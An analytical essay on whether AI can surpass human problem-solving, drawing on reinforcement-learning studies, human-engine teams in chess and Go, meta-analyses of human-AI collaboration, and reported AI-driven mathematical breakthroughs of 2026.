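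Other experiments have had mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models could solve problems that needed solution structures absent from the training, by reusing smaller parts they had mastered. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models usually struggled to combine two skills they had been trained on separately, and that their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem needed a new kind of strategy. How developers set up the training may explain some of the difference. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

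Work from the second half of 2026 mostly supports the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but much of the overall improvement came from better answer formatting.

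In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's choice of next word (or part of a word) whenever the two models' first choices differed. They differed about 4% of the time. The substitutions raised the base model's success rate from 10% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered about a third of the gain. With 256 attempts, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. In this case, training had mostly changed a few decisions, and it had somewhat reduced the variety of solutions.

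Cai and colleagues overcame the blind spot by adding a little teaching. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But the new ideas came from the teacher, and the most advanced models have no stronger AI to learn from. They would need people to supply the missing ideas, or need to search longer to find them.

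### What a bound set by the base model would mean

Whether reinforcement learning teaches language models fundamentally new reasoning was still in dispute in late 2026. Even if it only makes a base model's best rare outputs more common, it could take AI past the best people, because a base model's limits aren't human limits. A base model can combine ideas from more fields than any one person has mastered, and some of its rare outputs may be better than anything people have written.

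Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability on long problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will finish about once in a million attempts, so in practice it can't solve the problem. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will finish 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but an observer would reasonably say that the trained model can do something new. Yue and colleagues similarly note that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts.

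The experiments are also small. Researchers outside the large companies mostly study models with up to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. At the leading companies, according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as the first stage, or more. The failure of small models to invent a simple arithmetic method is weak evidence about what training at that scale can do, but better evidence that rewarding a model doesn't automatically produce new methods.

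### Running out of human text

The first stage of training faces a more practical limit because people don't write fast enough. Genewein and colleagues report that models are growing faster than the supply of new text that would improve them, and cite an estimate that suitable data could run out within this decade. Pictures, sound and video may last longer, but people can't produce those fast enough either.

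Training models on their own writing doesn't solve this by itself. If developers just repeat the process, performance levels off and can get worse, partly because each round loses some of the rarer material. AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own output, but only after a search had improved on the moves its network first proposed. A language model can do something similar by thinking for longer or making many attempts. Developers then train the next model on the best results, so that it produces at once what the previous model had to search for. Simulated worlds are another source of data that grows with computing power.

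Genewein and colleagues think the shortage of human text could slow progress but needn't stop it, provided such methods keep up with the growth of models. The methods seem most likely to keep up in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. This is less certain for work that takes judgement, such as choosing a research question, because uncaught errors would go into the next round of training. The shortage might therefore hold AI near human level in some fields even after it had far surpassed humans in others.

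### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, suggests a deeper limit. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world and testing their ideas against it, and then wrote them down. AI systems receive these concepts ready-made. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new ones without an agent that experiences the physical world and connects symbols to it. If this "abstraction barrier" exists, current systems could use superhuman speed and memory to combine human concepts, but could not add fundamentally new ones. Their rapid progress on tests would then come from mastering what people already know, and would slow once they had mastered it.

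Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question and illustrate it with a thought experiment. In it, a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They consider it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

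That is surely right, but no person alive in 1680 could have done it either. Physicists reached general relativity in 1915, after more than two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and measurements. The model in the thought experiment lacks both the later evidence and the later concepts, so we couldn't tell from its failure which lack was responsible.

A fairer test would be to ask the model for something that people did discover from the evidence of the time. Johannes Kepler had found that the square of a planet's orbital period *T* is proportional to the cube of its distance *r* from the Sun. By 1673 Christiaan Huygens had worked out that a body moving steadily in a circle accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*². Replacing *T*² with a multiple of *r*³ makes the acceleration proportional to 1/*r*², which is the inverse-square law of gravity for circular orbits. A system that could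 only recombine existing ideas might get this far. It would be more interesting to see whether the model could take Newton's larger step of recognising that one force both holds the Moon in its orbit and makes an apple fall, and building a general account of motion on it.

AlphaGo Zero is the obvious counterexample to the claim that machines can't get beyond human ideas. Defenders of that claim can answer that people had already turned Go into symbols, with fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas scientists have to work out what to measure. AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong evidence against such a limit in games, and perhaps in mathematics, but weaker evidence against one in physics or biology.

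Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems might overcome the barrier by learning from raw sensor data and by acting in the world. The systems would then have to test new concepts by experiment, and faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions or living things. This would limit the pace of discovery but wouldn't set a maximum level of ability.

The hypothesis is hard to test partly because nobody has said exactly what counts as a new concept. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture used a field of mathematics that people had developed. A defender of the hypothesis can describe all of these results as recombinations of existing ideas. But people also build new concepts from old ones, and under a strict enough definition, even Newton's concepts would not count as new. To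 test the hypothesis, the two sides would have to agree on a standard before seeing the results.

A model trained only on texts from before a certain date would count strongly against the barrier if it used evidence in those texts to arrive at a concept that people introduced later. So would an AI system that defined an idea of its own which specialists then adopted because it explained or predicted things that their existing concepts didn't. Accurate prediction alone would be weaker evidence. A model that forecast the positions of Venus from a cycle nobody had noticed would have picked up the pattern, but perhaps not in a form that it or anyone else could use to explain anything.

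Repeated failures could support the idea of a barrier if the models had mastered the science of the period, had the same evidence as the people who made the discovery, and kept failing as they became larger. The case would be stronger if similar models succeeded once they could run experiments. A single failure would mean little, because the model might just be weak, given that far less text survives from before Newton than modern models train on. A success would also mean little if modern footnotes in later editions had revealed the discovery. A cut-off at the end of 1904 would provide much more text, and the target could then be special relativity. Albert Einstein published that theory in 1905, having developed it largely by rethinking equations and measurements that physicists already had.

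## Do people using AI keep up with AI working alone?

Even if AI overtakes everyone who works without it, people using AI could stay ahead of AI working alone, as long as they improve on what each new model can do by itself. Chess has one of the longest records on this question, because teams that combine people with chess programs, called engines, have competed against engines playing alone since 2005.

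### Two amateurs and three computers

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, including several engines and other people. A large online tournament in 2005 attracted grandmasters with powerful computers, but Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1398, won it using three ordinary computers. They won the final 2.5–1.5 against Vladimir Dobrov, a Russian grandmaster who had a strong colleague and computers to help him, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher than they were. Without help, a player that far behind can expect to score about one point in 300 games.

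The specialised Hydra chess machines missed the quarter-finals of a Freestyle tournament, though their team said one was running a barely tested version (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*).

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked a few candidate moves, each analysed different ones, and then they compared their engines' evaluations of the results. They were weak players by tournament standards, but they knew from long experience which kinds of position each engine misjudged. They could also sometimes get round the "horizon effect", which makes an engine miss whatever lies just beyond the number of moves it looks ahead. In one game of the final, nearly every engine recommended the same pawn move, but the pair chose a queen move that fitted their plan, and they won.

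### How much did the human add, and until when?

The advantage was already small in those years. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 participants in the main stage of another freestyle tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). But it came sixth in the final, which a husband-and-wife team won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

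*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves in these tournaments and in computer-only games from the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choices, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes. The comparison is a little unfair to the teams because many of the computers had more time to calculate.

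By 2014 engines were much stronger. That year 30 invited players competed in the Freestyle Battle, where they could choose in each round whether to play as a team with their engines or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, the teams had played 96 games against engines playing alone and had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 56%.

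The teams played White, which moves first, more often than the engines did. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have averaged about 54% if they had played each colour equally often. That equals a lead of roughly 30 Elo points. The best engines gained about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020, so adding a person helped about as much as eight months of engine progress. With so few games, the whole lead could also be luck. Against a private engine on unusually powerful hardware, the teams only broke even, with 4 wins, 22 draws and 4 losses.

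One game from the tournament shows how a person could still help. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, exchanged pieces into an equal endgame and missed a winning queen check. Most engines initially rated the check as no better than a draw. Stockfish took three minutes to find it, and another engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above the other moves. But if somebody entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning idea in about half a minute. A person who suspected that the check was good could have saved the engine a lot of searching. Günes trusted the engines instead, and the opponent noticed the move.

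In 2017 a chess engine called Zor finished ahead of every human team in a $20,000 freestyle event. About 89% of the games were draws, and during the event Ozymandias pointed out in a forum discussion, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, that the tie-break would probably favour Zor if anyone caught up. People had probably stopped adding much by then, but nobody can date the change exactly because there are few other results. Ozymandias (2019) counts only three sponsored tournaments worth mentioning in the previous decade. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), says that teams of people and AI were useful for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go.

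### When nearly every game is a draw

Draws make it hard to tell whether people still add anything to engines in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move and the main international federation (ICCF) allows engine use. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, long before engines were strong, with twelve more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Aleksandr Dronov won the 29th with 3 wins and 13 draws, according to ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*.

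If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, then even a perfect player could rarely beat such opponents. That would be a limit of the task, and it could hide a real human contribution. The correspondence champion Edwards (2023) thinks people still contribute. When an engine rates several moves almost equally, Edwards thinks they would be "daft" to accept its first choice arbitrarily and should study how grandmasters have handled similar positions. This may well be good advice, but if the game would be drawn anyway, choosing a better move does little to change the result.

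Software has also taken over part of the human role in chess teams. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the person's main job in many teams was to decide which engine to trust when engines disagreed. The post quotes an account of researchers who combined up to ten chess-playing systems, starting with AlphaZero, into a program that switches to another system when one gets stuck. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone, and it didn't need a person to choose between the systems.

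One commenter on Gwern's remarks doubted that we can learn much about other work from games with fixed rules and a limited choice of moves. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had generalised from chess while human-engine teams were winning. Chess shows that a partnership between a person and an AI can stop being useful, but the timing could be very different in fields where nobody can write down the rules.

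### Go players after AlphaGo

People can also learn from AI and then work without it. Go players got access to a free AlphaGo-type engine in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of players' decisions had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones. Korean Army players, who had no access to the engine, did not improve significantly, which is good evidence that the engine caused the change.

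Shin and colleagues (2023) found that Go players' decisions also became more novel, and that greater novelty went with better decisions. They took this as a sign that AI had helped people find unexplored strategies. But *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to another explanation. Since 2017, human moves have matched a Go engine's choices much more often, which suggests that people copy it. A copied move can still be new to human Go, and if researchers use an engine to judge the quality of moves, copying will raise the players' scores.

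Go players have improved but have not come close to the best programs. No human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. A player rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against it. The exact figure means little, because ratings at the top of the scale come from games between programs.

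Better teaching might help. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes an attempt to extract ideas found only in the machine and teach them to people. A famous example of such an idea is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which the program estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. But people would have to absorb these ideas faster than new engines produced them, and the levelling off in less than two years is not encouraging.

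### A hundred experiments outside games

Chess and Go are unusual tasks, and the same thing may not happen elsewhere. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people alone, AI alone and people with AI performed on the same task, and together the experiments gave 370 comparisons. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing, and the participants included doctors, students and online workers.

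The comparisons use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, with a correction for small samples. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. But they scored 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 for the shortfall. This second comparison is slightly harsh, because choosing the better scorer in each experiment tends to favor whichever had better luck.

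The result depended on the type of task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination lost 0.27. When they created something such as text or an image, it gained 0.19. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, and that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision before the person made the final choice.

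Whether the person or the AI was better to begin with mattered even more. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

### Telling a better answer from a worse one

In more than 95% of these experiments, the person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision, so they could improve on the AI only by recognising when it was wrong. Two tasks from one experiment show the difference that recognising the AI's errors makes. The participants came from the same pool and the AI was equally accurate in both.

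| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. A simple model of that judgment assumes that people keep any answer on which they agree with the AI and otherwise choose between the two answers. If the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, exactly one of them is right on 48% of the hotel reviews, and the AI is right in 69% of those cases. The participants' overall accuracy was 69%, which under this model means they picked the right answer in only about 60% of those cases, less often than if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

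On 36% of the bird photographs, either the person or the AI is right but not both, and the person is the one who is right 61% of the time. To reach 90% accuracy overall, participants must have picked the right answer in about 86% of those cases, much better than the 61% they would have gotten by always trusting themselves.

A weaker partner can still be valuable in this model. The participants got only 55% of the hotel reviews right alone, but they were sometimes right when the AI was wrong. If they had been able to tell exactly when to trust themselves over the AI, they would have got 88% right.

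As AI improves, the person can add less and needs better judgement to add anything. Suppose the AI were right on 99% of the reviews and the person still on 55%. When only one of them was right, it would be the AI almost 99% of the time. To improve on the AI's accuracy, the person would have to choose the right answer in an even larger share of those cases, and perfect judgement would raise accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

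Judging an answer can be far easier than finding it, so people can contribute even when the AI is much better at producing answers. Someone who could never have discovered a proof may still find a mistake in it. But where a computer can check the answer, the AI can run that check without a person. People's judgement is most useful where no reliable check exists and they are still better judges than the AI. They can lose that advantage during a single project, as happened to the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis before the AI surpassed him.

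### Experiments with generative AI

Much of the AI in the 2024 analysis could only classify or predict. The same team now runs a version of the analysis that covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents search for new papers, read them and extract the numbers, following rules the researchers set in advance. The October 2026 results (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) draw on 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set.

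People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This loss looks larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap too much to conclude that it has grown. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. That supports the suggestion from 2024 that people lose when they try to second-guess an AI's whole answer. But this is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

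Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone. Most of this research therefore shows that AI helps people, but not whether people help AI. METR's pilot with two AI assistants also lacks this measurement, since every participant was a person with an assistant. A company could read the typical experiment as a success for teamwork even if the AI would have done better alone.

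The evidence has other weaknesses. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so few of the experiments can have used the best models of late 2026. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor for any particular job. The average loss is good evidence that letting a person make the final decision often worsens results, but it does not show that people have nothing to add.

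### Human redundancy as a test

Genewein and colleagues decided against the "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence, but it can serve as a test of whether people still add anything. A system meets the definition if *T* − *A* is close to zero across a very wide range of tasks, where *A* is the system's score alone and *T* is the score of the best possible team that includes it.

A sensible team would never score below *A*, because its members could let the AI work alone. The losses in the experiments come from particular ways of combining people and AI, so we can't infer from them what the best way would achieve. On the bird photographs, *T* was well above *A*.

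The best team would also never do worse than its human members alone, since they could ignore the system. So a system that passes the test must be at least as good as the people. But a system can be better than people and still fail the test, as chess engines did for several years. Engines had overtaken the best human player by 2006, yet a team with people in it won the freestyle final in 2007, and teams may still have had a small edge in 2014.

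By this test, the best engines have probably made people redundant at chess. General AI systems have not reached that point. Models still did badly on the judgement tasks in METR's November update, and Google DeepMind reported in October that people had to steer or contribute to most of its code changes.

### Choosing goals and judging usefulness

Some people think humans could never be redundant by this test in practice, because AI needs someone to decide what is worth doing. Genewein and colleagues rejected the definition partly for this reason.

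This is a good reason not to call people obsolete, but much of it has nothing to do with problem-solving ability. Someone who hires an architect has to say how many bedrooms they want and whether they like the design. The architect needs this information to do the job well, but providing it doesn't make the client any better at designing houses. Similarly, people may remain the best source of information about their own wishes however capable AI becomes.

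Some choices that sound like goal-setting take ability. A medical researcher's decision to work on Alzheimer's disease reflects a view about what matters, but correctly guessing which of twenty possible causes to investigate first is part of solving the problem. On open-ended problems, choosing a good direction may be worth more than years of careful work in a bad one, so people who still chose better than AI would add to its problem-solving ability.

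An experiment could separate ability from knowledge of what the client wants by fixing the goal in advance. Researchers would give the same written brief to an AI working alone and to a team of experts using that AI, let both ask the client the same questions, and have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. If the team still did better, the difference would reflect ability, because both sides would have had the same information.

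## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show about a human ceiling?

Mathematics is the hardest available test of the idea that people with tools are already close to the best possible problem solver. Experts had worked on its famous open problems for decades, often with computers, and unlike FrontierMath problems, these had no known answers. In 2026 AI systems solved dozens of them, some alone and some with a mathematician's guidance.

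### From literature search to hundreds of results

At the start of 2026, AI helped mathematicians mostly by finding existing results. Human Progress quotes a magazine report that AI tools had helped settle about 100 of Paul Erdős's problems in a few months, mainly through "a kind of souped-up literature search". In at least two cases, a language model had built an original proof with little human input. *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026) reports that, as late as June, leading models fell short of the best mathematicians on First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics.

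OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture had come out a month earlier, and larger results followed.

| Date in 2026 | What was solved | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| August | Ten long-standing problems, some only in part | Under $2,000 each |
| September | The Navier–Stokes problem | 10,000 AI agents, about 88 hours |
| October | 372 open problems, some only in part | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each |
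| November | The Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician and Claude, about 41 days |

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented the August results. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company gave the cost of its successes but not the number of failures. The Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions, is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Hutchison (2026), in *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey*, reports how long OpenAI's agents took, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. OpenAI said that almost all the October results, by contrast, came from a single agent and a single prompt.

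### The October release

The October release is the most useful for judging ability, because OpenAI also stated how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

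According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, including the failures raises the cost about elevenfold, to between $1,100 and $11,000 per result. That is still less than a university would pay a mathematician for a few months.

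Some of the papers contained mistakes. Grossman (2026) reports in *Mathslopapocalypse* that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 more within a day. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for new mathematics. They found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. OpenAI was adding formal proofs after the release, which may explain the difference. Fortnow (2026) notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* that OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

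The 9% success rate was on problems that nobody had solved, and it depends on which problems OpenAI picked. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that the company had not shared how it chose them. If it left out problems that looked hopeless, the model would do worse on open problems in general.

### How many of the famous problems?

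*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, because a company could otherwise fill a list with obscure questions that few people had tried to answer. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. In those earlier years, mathematicians resolved at most four in a single year and averaged less than one, so the recent pace is at least 68 times as fast.

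The count includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so it measures AI's effect on the field, not what AI can do alone. Mentions also measure fame better than difficulty, but fame is the right thing to measure here because it suggests that many people had tried the problem or wanted the answer. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist who reviewed that part of OpenAI's October list, wrote that it contained almost all the major open problems in the field.

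ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare pairs and judge which is more important. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 500 as having apparent proofs in the October release. Both rankings indicate that AI's successes were not limited to minor questions, though djbinder's is the better evidence because it doesn't rely on AI to judge importance.

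djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and about a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report a similar share for the October release, 78 out of 372. One counterexample disproves a general claim, and a computer can sometimes find it by trying huge numbers of cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But even a counterexample can require a new argument, as the one to the unit distance conjecture did.

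This pace can't last, because at most 68 of the 100 problems remain. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that AI is using up good open problems in a non-renewable way. Anybody can invent more problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most would teach mathematicians nothing. Tao compares this to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. If the number of famous problems solved each year falls after 2026, the cause may be a shortage of them, so the fall alone would not be evidence of a limit on AI.

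### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where this function equals zero all lie in a strip of the complex plane between real parts 0 and 1. The hypothesis says that these other points all lie on the middle line of the strip, where the real part is 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can be from its expected value.

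One paper in OpenAI's October release had already proved a weaker result, that no zeros have a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver whose width shrinks towards zero. The new result limits the error in the predicted number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis reduces it to roughly *x*^(1/2). About 1.8 × 10²² of the numbers below 10²⁴ are prime. Ignoring smaller factors, the first bound allows the prediction to be off by 10²¹ and the second by only 10¹².

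Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis on November 20. He had worked on it with Claude for about 41 days, by Hutchison's account. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of the work as months of repeated, expert-guided exchanges, unlike the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Because they worked together, the proof doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone.

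There was no paper to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day:

1. They confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
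2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with the statement in Mathlib, in case the code proved something that only looked similar.
4. Several independently written programs checked every logical step. Two of these programs come with a proof of their own, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

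Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check that found the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The shorter version passed the same kinds of check.

The proof is therefore correct, though people don't yet understand it. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It explains how the hypothesis follows from thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright, and Rubinstein calls it a work in progress. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. It was written by a person in ordinary mathematical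 prose. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

### What the results rule out

The results refute the claim that people using the tools available before modern AI were close to the best possible at solving open mathematical problems. If they had been, AI could not have resolved so many famous problems in six months. As with AlphaFold, the claim can still be defended only if people's tools include the AI that surpassed them.

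The results don't prove that AI would outperform the huge team of experts that Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence should outperform. Mathematicians might have solved these problems too if they had tried harder. They divide their time between thousands of questions, teach, and rarely work in large groups, and nobody has given the Riemann hypothesis as much organised effort as such a team would. But generations of mathematicians did work on the hypothesis, and it seems unlikely that better coordination alone would have let them solve it in 41 days.

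The results also refute the strongest version of the training limit, the claim that a system trained on human work can't answer questions that no person could. In 2023 Cunningham found no clear case of a language model answering such a question, but there are now hundreds.

The 2026 results provide less evidence about Chollet's efficiency limit, because a proof can be found by thought alone, without new observations. The models were also trained on far more mathematics than any person could read, so they may have outperformed people while learning less efficiently, as AlphaGo Zero did.

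In a few cases we can now measure how close people had come to a task's limit. The usual way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps, and decades of human work had reduced this to about *n*^2.37. OpenAI's October release included a method that takes about *n*^2.25, and in November the company added a proof that no method can do better, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). People had therefore covered about 84% of the distance from an exponent of 3 to the limit of 2.25. For a table with a million rows, the best human method would take about five times as many steps as the new one, ignoring constant factors.

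People had already reached the limit on another problem. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method for splitting a network into two groups that cuts at least 87.8% as many links as the best possible split. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October, implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless a vast class of apparently hard problems is easy. With that exception, no AI, however intelligent, will improve on the guarantee with a fast method on an ordinary computer. Both examples limit how good a method can be, but an AI could still be much better than people at finding the best one.

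### Speed, breadth and new ideas

AI could outdo mathematicians by searching faster, by knowing more or by having ideas that people would not have had. Speed and knowledge would be enough to solve many more problems, but they might stop helping once AI had tried every useful combination of existing ideas, as the abstraction barrier hypothesis predicts.

Speed clearly mattered for the Navier–Stokes problem. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for a combined 100 years. Speed explains less about the October results. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces. A person talking through a problem at 150 words a minute would need between two weeks and ten months of full-time work to say the same amount. Including the failed attempts raises this to between five months and nine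 years. Words are a crude measure of thought, but many mathematicians have spent years on a single problem, so the amount of thinking probably doesn't fully explain these results.

Breadth of knowledge probably matters more. Scientific American describes how Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that had settled one of Erdős's problems without anyone noticing. Gemini only retrieved that result, but later proofs apply old ideas where nobody had thought to use them. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who responded to the October release, has a favourite trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in the solutions to two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart", and called those solutions "deeply creative". The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the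 number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, and few people, if any, could readily recall all of that.

When mathematicians recognise their own techniques in an AI's proof, the AI may still have done more than copy them. Sauer had also been surprised by how many problems the trick could solve, and mathematicians earn much of their reputation by applying known methods in unexpected places. But such proofs are weak evidence against an abstraction barrier, because people who believe in one also expect AI to be good at combining human ideas.

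Proofs in which experts see ideas that are new to them would be better evidence. The AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the clearest example so far. The conjecture concerns puzzles whose rules each link two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that no fast method can reliably distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can, again unless that vast class of hard problems is easy. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Her opinion carries weight because she knows what people had tried.

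Another example is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1970 mathematicians finished proving that no algorithm can determine, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Whether an algorithm could do this for solutions in fractions remained open. People had hoped to use the 1970 result to settle this by describing the whole numbers within the fractions with a formula of a certain simple kind, but nobody could find the formula. Leech and colleagues explain that the AI's proof avoids this step. The proof also relies on two other new results that the model produced in the same release.

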